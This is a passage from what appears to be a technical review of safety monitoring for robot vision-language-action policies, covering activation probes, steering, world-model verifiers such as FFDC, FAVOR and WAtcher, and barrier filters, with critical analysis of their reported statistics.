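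Molinari and colleagues built only the first of the four steps. They did not train a sparse autoencoder, write a veto rule or run the monitor on a robot. Their probes predict an average over the image's patches. The paper proves that the change in this average equals the average of the patches' changes, but the average cannot be used to locate a change on the table or the arm. The team supports the second step by citing interpretable features found in the image encoder CLIP, but OpenVLA uses two other encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2.

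Another problem with the second step is that a change can be negative, while the features of an autoencoder trained on scenes are always zero or positive. Suppose the feature "mug on table" falls from 3 to 1 as the robot lifts one of several mugs. ReLU would set the change of −2 to zero, so the monitor would miss it. One remedy is to add the predicted change to the current embedding, run the autoencoder on both the current and the updated embedding, and compare the features.

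### What would happen under a different action

Even a perfect version of this probe would lack information that a safety filter needs. Suppose a robot carries coffee in opaque mugs, some full and some half full, and its policy always moves them slowly. A hand then enters the robot's path, and a filter has to decide whether to swerve.

| Action | Full mug | Half-full mug |
|---|---|---|
| Carry slowly (the policy's choice) | No spill | No spill |
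| Swerve | Spill | No spill |

Every recorded run belongs in the first row, so a probe trained on those runs can predict "no spill" every time and be right. The runs provide no evidence about the second row, even if the activations encode how full the mug is, because no training example links fullness to a spill.

The mathematics in the paper has the same gap. Molinari and colleagues describe the scene's evolution as e_(t+1) = F(e_t), with no action in the formula. If the true dynamics are f(x, a) and the policy chooses a = π(x), the recordings reveal only

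F(x) = f(x, π(x))

Many different functions f give the same results for the policy's own actions but different results for all others. F alone is therefore not enough to use a control barrier function or the safety Bellman equation. The first depends on how the gap to an obstacle changes with the command u, and the second takes a maximum over all the actions the robot could choose.

The probe also has no input for the filter's action. If the filter replaced the slow carry with a swerve, the activations already computed from the image and instruction would stay the same, and so would the prediction. OpenVLA generates its action one token at a time, so an engineer could insert the tokens for a swerve and read the activations that follow, but Molinari and colleagues did not test this.

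More varied recordings would help, but they can mislead. Suppose swerving always spills a full mug but never a half-full one. A person guiding the robot can feel the mug's weight, and swerves in 90 of 100 runs with a half-full mug but only 10 of 100 with a full one. Only 10% of the recorded swerves end in a spill, but half would if the robot swerved regardless of the mug's weight. Statisticians call this problem, in which a hidden cause affects both the action and its result, confounding. *WhatIf* (2026) derives conditions under which recorded transitions match what would happen if the robot simply chose the action, and distinguishes confounding from ordinary gaps in what the robot can observe.

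Working out in hindsight what a different action would have done is harder still, because no recording contains two actions taken from the same state under the same hidden disturbance. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes starting from the actual outcome and adding the difference a world model predicts between the two actions' outcomes. This is exact when the effects of the action and the disturbance add together, and a good approximation for a boat's engine and the current. It would fail for the coffee, because the effect of a swerve depends on how full the mug is.

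The Latent Safety Filter's separately trained world model takes the proposed action as an input, but that does not ensure that it uses the action properly. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) tested another world model by running a simulator from the same state with different actions. Even when the outcomes looked clearly different, the model's predictions changed too little. This weakness had not shown up on recorded runs, where the model's prediction error was low. The same test would suit OpenVLA if its probes were changed to accept an alternative action.

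For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues needed a simulator to compare actions. At each decision, π0.5 generated 16 action chunks, the simulator ran the first five actions of each, and the probe scored the resulting images. The selection rule also used the simulator's reward and success signals. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%.

### Does the policy use what a probe can read?

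Researchers test whether a policy uses a feature by changing the feature while the policy runs, which they call steering. Ahmed and colleagues did this with MIND's features. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* applies the same test to learned game simulators and finds that shifting the internal state along a probe's direction changes the predictions accordingly. Molinari and colleagues did not steer OpenVLA's features, but other teams have steered simpler features in VLAs.

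*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to steer these models by setting the activations of individual neurons. In each layer's feedforward part, neuron i adds a fixed vector w_i, multiplied by its activation f_i, to the output. The team found the words in the model's vocabulary that each vector most resembles, grouped the vectors related to ideas such as "fast" or "up", and held the corresponding neurons' activations at a constant value. The method needs no training data.

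Häon and colleagues tested OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, with ten runs of each task per setting. The gripper moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones. On a real UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, "low" produced the lowest lifts, but "high" produced lifts much like those without intervention. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unmodified actions, and the researchers compared the movements generated by the steered versions. The "slow" movements were the slowest, and the "fast" ones again resembled the baseline. The researchers also found that a vector's meaning can shift between models, between tasks and over time, so a monitor built on such vectors would need checking after every update of the policy.

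*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) combines steering with linear probes. Across four VLAs, the probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00. They recovered the commanded motion less well, and the R² for commanded motion fell by about a third from simulated to real-world data.

To control a feature, the method shifts the activations by the smallest amount that brings the probe's reading inside a chosen range. If the reading ξ exceeds the upper limit ξ_max, the shift is

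u = (ξ_max − ξ)·W / ‖W‖²

where W holds the probe's weights. Suppose W = (3, 4), the reading is 0.15 and the limit is 0.10. The shift is then (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers the reading by exactly 0.05. This resembles the smallest correction made by a barrier filter, but the guarantee applies to the probe's reading and not to the robot's motion.

The table shows how often π0.5 made the preferred choice, as a percentage of 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 real runs for each of the others.

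| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Reworded prompt | Häon's method | Feature control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

This is good evidence that the activations affect which object the robot picks and how it holds it. However, 50 successes in 50 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%, and the team fitted each probe to runs of the same task. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety and could complement filters that act on the output. They also tried to keep the robot from lifting an object above 10 centimetres, or from carrying it below 20 centimetres. Clipping the commanded motion worked well for both and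 did not require access to the activations.

Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA to find features without choosing them in advance. They inspected 120 features and could interpret 95. Most features, however, were tied to particular training episodes, so one that has been interpreted may stop working in a new kitchen. A classifier trained on 30 manually annotated examples labelled only 42 of OpenVLA's 9,389 features as general. For π0.5, it labelled 188 of 7,175 as general after fine-tuning on LIBERO and 719 of 6,649 after fine-tuning on DROID, a much more varied set of real recordings.

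Two of the general features had clear effects when the team steered π0.5 in simulation. One is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object, and strengthening it made the robot hover there without grasping. The other is active while the robot carries an object, and strengthening it sent the robot straight to the destination without picking anything up. In one of these runs, the robot pushed the basket out of the way. The most active features reappeared when the team retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, so they are probably not an accident of training. But many equally interpretable features had little or no predictable effect when steered. Swann and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a monitor that warns when the policy relies on memorized features.

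In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) made a much larger intervention. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into two layers of its action expert during another. The robot followed the motion of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording, and the gripper went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

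Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 learns motions tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, because it overwrites activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Doing this at every step nearly replays the recorded commands, and a replay would miss a moved object whatever the policy had learned. The result does show that late activations determine the motion.

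Their other tests show that information a probe can read from activations may not affect the model's behaviour. A probe could tell the kinds of prompt apart with over 99% accuracy, yet π0.5 still performed the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to.

They also replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions. When the autoencoder worked on activations averaged over the action tokens, the reconstruction retained more than 95% of the variation, but task success fell from 81% to 3%. With a separate reconstruction for each token, the robot still worked. The proposed monitor would only read activations, so it could not break the policy this way. But averaging can evidently lose details that matter for action, and Molinari and colleagues' probes use averages throughout.

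### Inputs for a barrier or reachability filter

A barrier filter needs distances. Buurmeijer and colleagues recovered the gripper's position, but the joint encoders already measure this far more precisely. If the position varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 1 centimetre, and an R² of 0.81 leaves 4.4 centimetres, more than twice the distance at which AEGIS first intervenes. For other objects, they cite Lu and colleagues, who had decoded spatial relations between objects from OpenVLA. Knowing that "the bowl is on the plate" could help a filter choose which objects to protect, but does not give a distance. Activations might also yield object coordinates, which would need the same accuracy checks as a camera-based detector.

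Task phase is a more promising input. KNOWS could use a feature that is active during carrying to determine when to treat the cup in the gripper as part of the arm instead of as an obstacle, as VLPSA does after a grasp. A force or gripper sensor should confirm the grasp, since a false reading of the feature would remove protection against a real obstacle.

The activations could also indicate where the robot is heading. π0.5 already outputs a second of planned motion, which a filter can check directly. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so a forecast 1.5 seconds ahead would be new information. A filter could slow the arm early when the forecast shows it moving toward a person. As in the hot-pan example, the forecast should only be able to make the filter more cautious.

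Both kinds of filter need to predict how the scene would respond to an action the policy did not choose, and none of these experiments recovered that information. The arm's own movement can be calculated from its geometry. Predicting how the coffee would respond would require a physical model, a simulator, or recordings that include swerves with both full and half-full mugs.

These studies also don't bound the probe's largest error. R² measures average accuracy over a test set, but a proof of forward invariance requires a bound that holds in every state the robot can reach. Conformal calibration could bound how often the error exceeds a given size, but engineers would have to collect the calibration runs with the filter on, because its interventions change the robot's behaviour.

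## Comparing a policy's predicted future with what happens

Engineers can only estimate what future OpenVLA predicts by fitting probes to its activations. A world-action model outputs its prediction directly, as images or as latent states that a decoder can turn into images. A person can check from these images whether the plan ends with, for example, a mug on its hook, and a monitor can compare them with the camera images that arrive while the robot moves.

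### Two ways to generate a future and an action

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, distinguish two designs. Let o be the future observations, a the future actions, and c the images, joint positions and instruction that the model receives. A joint-prediction model, such as Cosmos Policy, generates both together from

p(o, a | c)

An inverse-dynamics model, such as LingBot-VA, works in two stages:

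p(o, a | c) = p(o | c) · p(a | o, c)

Some policies first generate a future, such as frames of a plate moving into the sink, and then infer the actions that would produce it. Any joint distribution over futures and actions can be split this way, so designs that model both differ in the order of computation, not in what they could represent.

Both inverse-dynamics and joint-prediction models can produce realistic frames that do not show what their actions will do. An inverse-dynamics model first predicts frames that show a goal, such as a plate in the sink, and then infers the actions to reach it. If it infers the wrong actions, the frames still show the plate in the sink. A joint-prediction model generates frames and actions together, but only training keeps them compatible.

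Generating video is also slow. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *WAtcher* that some developers use video prediction only in training and skip it when the robot works. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* that skipping it can lower task success only slightly. They tested a VLA on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the cameras, lighting and layout of the LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 71.8% of runs without any future prediction. One design trained the backbone's visual features to predict future ones and reached 74.1% with the predictor removed before operation. The best design reached 76.2%. During operation, it still runs a separate network for the future, but without the small layer that turns the network's activations into a prediction.

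Only one of the four designs tested outputs a finished prediction during operation, as image features instead of pictures, and it reached 74.7%. A developer interested only in task success therefore has little reason to keep a prediction that a monitor could use. However, keeping the small layer in the best design would probably add little overhead.

### FFDC, a check that runs during the plan

*When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the predicted future to decide how long a robot should follow its plan. The policy is based on Motus, a joint-prediction model, and generates up to 64 actions with matching latent frames. In the real-robot runs, each plan lasted about six seconds including planning time, so without a check the last actions would depend on an image several seconds old.

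Their verifier, FFDC, is a small transformer that receives

- the instruction, as Motus has encoded it,
- the predicted frames for the recent past and the near future,
- the latest camera image, and
- the next segment of planned actions.

Motus computes everything the checks need except the camera image once per plan, and FFDC keeps these values in memory. Each check only encodes the new image and relates it to the stored values, which takes 15 milliseconds. Within the verifier, each predicted frame can draw only on actions planned for that moment or earlier. The verifier outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. The robot continues if the score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it drops the remaining actions and Motus makes a new plan.

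FFDC learns from examples which mismatches between the predicted and actual images matter. A simpler monitor would replan whenever the images differed too much, but it could react to a shadow that changes many pixels without affecting the task and miss a mug handle slightly too far to the left, which changes few pixels but can ruin the next movement. FFDC's valid examples come from demonstrations and successful runs, and its invalid ones come from failed runs and from demonstrations that the team corrupted, for example by reversing gripper commands, swapping actions or adding noise to the second half of a segment.

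In one simulated run, the robot had to hang a mug. It executed 64 actions, stopped 32 actions into the next plan when the score fell, and finished with a new plan of six actions. A robot that always executed all 64 actions failed.

### How much the verifier adds

The main test used RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 100 runs per task. The table shows the results in randomised scenes.

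| Method | Success | Time per run | Plans per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Motus, 16 actions per plan | 85.66% | 24.5 s | 5.47 |
| Retrained Motus, 64 actions, no check | 87.40% | 13.7 s | 1.68 |
| Threshold on latent mismatch | 85.44% | 16.6 s | 1.77 |
| FFDC | 88.20% | 16.2 s | 1.69 |

The paper's abstract reports that FFDC improved success by 2.54 percentage points over the original Motus and cut the number of plans by 69%. Retraining Motus to plan further ahead, without a verifier, accounts for 1.74 of those points and the whole reduction in plans. The verifier adds the other 0.80 points, which is within the margin of error for 5,000 independent runs per method. In scenes without randomisation, it added 1.44 points, slightly more than chance would easily explain.

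The mismatch threshold did worse than no check. A monitor that cannot distinguish harmless differences from important ones may interrupt too many good plans, which hurts performance.

FFDC made a larger difference on a real two-armed Unitree G1D robot. Over six tasks, including pouring from a bowl and stacking blocks, the robot succeeded in 75.0% of runs with FFDC and 61.7% when it executed 64 actions unchecked. With 16 actions per plan, it succeeded in 65.8% and took twice as long. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 20 runs per task, or 120 per method. If so, the gain over unchecked execution is probably real but could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points. Wang and colleagues point out that real motors add variability and noise, which gives a verifier more errors to catch.

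It is less clear how FFDC uses the predicted future. On the five hardest simulated tasks, success was 76.4% with the full verifier, 71.6% without the predicted frames and 72.4% without the current camera image. A verifier without the current image cannot compare a prediction with what happened, yet it did about as well as the one without predicted frames. With 500 runs per version, all these differences are within the margin of error.

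A separate analysis matched runs with FFDC to unchecked runs of the same task with the same starting conditions. When FFDC called for a new plan, 77.8% of the matching unchecked runs failed, compared with 31.6% when it let the plan continue. The score therefore helps predict failure, but its training labels, like SAFE's, do not mark harm.

### Agreement as a sign of success

Ruan and colleagues tested whether plain agreement between prediction and reality can indicate failure. Their consistency score is

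consistency = e^(−0.1·d)

where d is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual latent states. A perfect prediction scores 1. They ran Cosmos Policy on simulated kitchen tasks and LingBot-VA on RoboTwin, and averaged the score over each run.

Ruan and colleagues report that consistency predicted success with an AUROC of 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. However, they calculated these figures only on tasks where successful runs had higher average consistency than failed runs. This selection inflates the result, because even a random score would average higher for successful runs in about half the tasks, and its AUROC on those tasks alone would exceed 0.5.

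Their other results allow a rough correction. Over all tasks, the average gap between successes and failures was 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.76. Both are still better than chance, but they rely on scores from complete runs, which a live monitor would not have.

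### Why a stalled robot looks reliable

In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs had higher consistency than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to "background collapse", in which the robot stalls, the model predicts an almost motionless scene, and the prediction is correct because nothing moves.

Suppose two runs have the following prediction errors d at four checks. In the second run, the robot misses its grasp at the second check and then stops moving.

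| Run | Errors | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3, 5, 4, 2 | 0.74, 0.61, 0.67, 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Failure | 3, 6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.74, 0.55, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81 |

The failed run gets the higher average because two easy predictions outweigh the bad one. A robot therefore looks more reliable the longer it stands still. Ruan and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Consistency tended to be lower when the scene was changing more, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA.

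A monitor could partly correct for this by comparing the model's error with the error of predicting that nothing will move. It could also add a progress score like the one fitted to π0.5's activations, which rises when a robot stops making progress. Neither change would make consistency a measure of safety, because a model that correctly predicts that the arm will knock over a glass is still perfectly consistent.

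### Returning to the predicted path

After a monitor finds a mismatch, the robot needs a way to recover. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, argue that a new plan often fails because the robot is already in a situation unlike its training data. Their method, FAVOR, uses the predicted frames to identify what the robot should restore.

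FAVOR works with an inverse-dynamics version of Fast-WAM. A learned verifier compares each camera image, patch by patch, with the frame predicted for that moment, and also receives the actions executed since the prediction. If the verifier raises an alarm, a vision-language model receives both images and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". Changing the instruction has little effect on the policy, so FAVOR amplifies the instruction's effect on the predicted future, much as Fang and colleagues did for π0.5's actions. The new prediction was nearly identical to the old one at an ordinary setting, but showed the arm grasping the requested cup when the effect was multiplied by five.

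On LIBERO, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.944 for a plain distance between image features and 0.956 for a pixel comparison. With each threshold set for 5% false alarms, the verifier caught 97% of failures, the feature distance 74% and the pixel comparison 68%. Judging by these percentages, the test seems to have had only 34 failures. Qin and colleagues score each run by its highest value, and failed runs are longer, which may have helped every method but does not explain the verifier's lead.

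Recovery was much less successful than detection. Over 4,000 runs on LIBERO, FAVOR raised success from 97.85% to 98.10%, reducing failures from 86 to 76. On LIBERO-Plus, success rose from 72.60% to 72.98%, or about six more successes in 1,698 runs. Replanning after the same alarms, without a corrective instruction, prevented three failures on LIBERO and none on LIBERO-Plus. A better detector would therefore help this policy little until the robot can respond better to alarms.

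### After the action or before it

FFDC, FAVOR and the consistency score all need a camera image taken after the robot starts carrying out its plan. They can still detect a problem in time if a knife slips in the gripper on its way to the drawer. The same is true if a hand enters the scene, because the hand is missing from the predicted frames and the mismatch appears before contact.

The comparison reveals the error too late if the model has overlooked a clear glass, because the prediction and the camera images agree until the gripper touches it. Suppose the gripper moves at 20 centimetres per second, a new image arrives at the moment of contact, the check takes 15 milliseconds and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to brake. The gripper then travels another 2.3 centimetres, enough to tip the glass over.

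Even with more frequent or fresher predictions, a monitor must wait for the next camera image before it can compare a prediction with what happened. *CheckVLA* (2026), for example, describes a separate world model that makes a new short forecast from each image, using the actions the robot is still committed to. This keeps the forecast from drifting as the robot continues an old plan. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several other verifiers that compare predicted and observed changes.

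A check that runs before the robot acts has to evaluate the prediction itself. Ruan and colleagues tested one such check that needs no extra training. The model generates eight candidate futures with their actions, and the robot executes the candidate whose future is closest to the average of all eight. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 67.3% for Cosmos Policy and from 90.2% to 93.0% for LingBot-VA, but both gains are within the margin of error. The eight futures can also agree closely but all omit the glass, in which case the robot can still hit it.

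WAtcher learns from recorded hazards how to judge a prediction. Its policy proposes a chunk of 16 actions. The same model then holds those actions fixed and generates the future they would produce, in two denoising steps. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, takes the current images, the predicted images, the robot's state and the actions, and estimates the risk of each action and of the whole chunk. If the highest risk exceeds a threshold, the robot moves back toward where its last accepted chunk began. In simulation, three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop. The check adds 32 milliseconds to the policy's 92.

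Most of the monitors described so far learn from task success and failure. Safe-Guard's labels mark physical events instead, such as an unintended contact, a dropped object or a knife touching a person's hand. Shan and colleagues altered demonstrations to produce such events, mostly in simulation, and collected 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

They then ran 400 simulated trials on four tasks from the training data, in new scenes.

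| Check before each chunk | Trials with a hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Safe-Guard without predicted frames | 16.8% |
| A similar monitor with a separate world model | 15.3% |
| Safe-Guard | 10.8% |

The current images and planned actions account for more than half of the improvement, and the predicted frames account for the rest. The frames have to show the result of the actions being tested. In an offline comparison, such frames improved balanced accuracy by 4.8 points over the current images alone, while frames predicted for the policy's original plan improved it by only 1.1 points.

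The benefit also depends on the type of hazard. A conventional collision check with exact geometry from the simulator reduced the number of trials with an unintended contact from 52 to 11, but the number with a dropped or slipping object only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced the number with a dropped or slipping object to 25. That is still many, but the reduction is good evidence that a policy's predictions can help with hazards that distance does not capture.

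On a real UR7e arm, Safe-Guard reduced hazards in deliberately risky scenes from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. A collision check based on a depth camera reduced them to 19, and Safe-Guard without predicted frames reduced them to 13. The team had adapted Safe-Guard to the robot with 258 examples checked by people. It is much weaker without examples from the task. On four unfamiliar simulated tasks, it reduced hazards from 29.8% to 17.3% of trials, and its balanced accuracy in an offline test was 76%, compared with 92% on familiar tasks.

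### Does the prediction depend on the action?

A barrier or reachability filter needs both a warning and predictions that change correctly with the action. The probes on OpenVLA could not provide such predictions.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a safety filter that predicted outcomes with an exact copy of the simulator. At each decision, the policy, π0.5, proposed up to 16 action chunks, and the copy predicted the result of each. The filter executed the policy's first choice if it was predicted to be safe and otherwise looked for a safer chunk or tried lifting the gripper. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot moved a non-target object by more than 5 millimetres or tilted a carried object too far. On ten long tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%.

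Learned models could not replace the simulator. The best critics, networks trained to estimate the risk of each action chunk, separated dangerous moments from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.864. But a critic given no information about the chunk did equally well, so the critics were mainly detecting dangerous scenes. When they ranked chunks proposed at the same moment, their AUROC was between 0.551 and 0.560, close to chance.

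Cosmos Policy's predicted frames did little better. When a chunk disturbed an object, the predicted position was wrong by a median of 6.5 millimetres. Assuming that the object would not move gave an error of 5.8 millimetres. In 26 decisions where the first choice was unsafe but a safe one was available, the predictions led to a safe chunk 42% of the time. Picking at random would have led to one 34% of the time, and using the true future frames would have done so 65% of the time.

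These results seem to conflict with WAtcher's, but the training data differed. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions used to train Bolla's critics included both safe and unsafe chunks, whereas Shan and colleagues created hazardous variations of safe motions. Lowering the gripper into the table is also easier to recognise than a small difference between two samples from the same policy. Replacing the actions with those from another example reduced Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy by 36.8 points, so it does use them. The WAtcher experiments do not settle the harder question of whether Safe-Guard could rank π0.5's own proposals.

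A filter may not need to rank all 16 chunks. In Bolla's tests, most of the benefit remained when the filter compared only the first choice with one or two short lifting motions and ignored the other 15 chunks. Predicting that a lift is safer than a collision should be easier than choosing among 16 similar reaches, but these tests still used the exact simulator to make the comparison.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, found a related error in small world models for simulated navigation, reaching and pushing. They took a recorded action and its outcome, then searched for a nearby action that the model considered a better match for that outcome. They measured the match by the prediction error

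E(a) = ‖P(z, a) − z′‖²

where P(z, a) is the latent state predicted after action a, and z′ is the one that followed in the recording. The search often found an action with a lower error than the recorded one. When the team executed such actions in the simulator, they ended farther from the recorded outcome.

For example, suppose a 5-centimetre push would move a block exactly to its target. The model might predict an error of 0.04 for that push and 0.01 for a 6-centimetre push, so a planner would choose the longer push and overshoot. A reachability filter can have the same problem because it searches for the action with the highest predicted safety, and it can choose one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it.

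Their remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the nearby actions have a lower average error than the recorded ones. This improved planning success in every test, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The remedy might not work as well for a world-action model, which is far larger than the models tested.

### From predicted images to distances

A barrier function needs distances in metres, but a predicted image contains only pixels. To fit ellipsoids like those in *Your Model Already Knows* to a predicted frame, a program would have to find each object, estimate its depth and allow for parts hidden from the camera.

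The frames are also coarse. WAtcher generates futures at 160 by 192 pixels, shared among all its camera views. If a single view filled the whole width and covered 80 centimetres of table, each pixel would span about 4 millimetres.

The accuracy a filter needs depends on its safety rule. Bolla added random errors to the object positions the simulator used for its predictions. A median error of 3.2 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Bolla's rule was unusually sensitive because it counted any movement above 5 millimetres as a violation. Agarwal's barrier filter kept most of its benefit when its ellipsoid was 25 millimetres out of place. Predicted positions might therefore be accurate enough for avoiding a bottle but not for working between tightly packed objects.

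A predicted future could have nearly correct geometry and still be wrong about what happens after contact, such as whether a mug will slide. On the long tasks, changing the simulator's friction by 10% reduced how often the filter chose a safe chunk to between 64% and 69%. With a median position error of 9.4 millimetres, the rate was 82%.

Large errors in estimated positions matter more than typical ones. Bolla's image-based position estimator had a median error of 0.56 millimetres for objects the robot was supposed to avoid, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 millimetres. For objects involved in the task, a tenth exceeded 19.5 millimetres. The filter lost more of its benefit with this estimator than with random errors of a similar median size.

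Conformal calibration could provide a margin for these errors. Engineers would record how much the model overestimates the smallest clearance in each run, and choose a margin q that covers, say, 95% of new runs. The filter would then use

h_safe = h_predicted − q

If the predicted clearance is 4 centimetres and the margin q is 2.5, the filter treats the clearance as 1.5. As with a probe's readings, engineers would have to collect the calibration runs with the filter on. Even then, a run in the 5% that the margin doesn't cover could end in a collision, so the margin does not prove forward invariance.

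*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes using a world model more cautiously. A separate shield determines which actions the robot may take, and the world model's risk estimate can only help choose among those actions or trigger a fallback. If the world model wrongly predicts that a path is clear, the robot may choose a worse action, but the shield still blocks any action that violates its limits.
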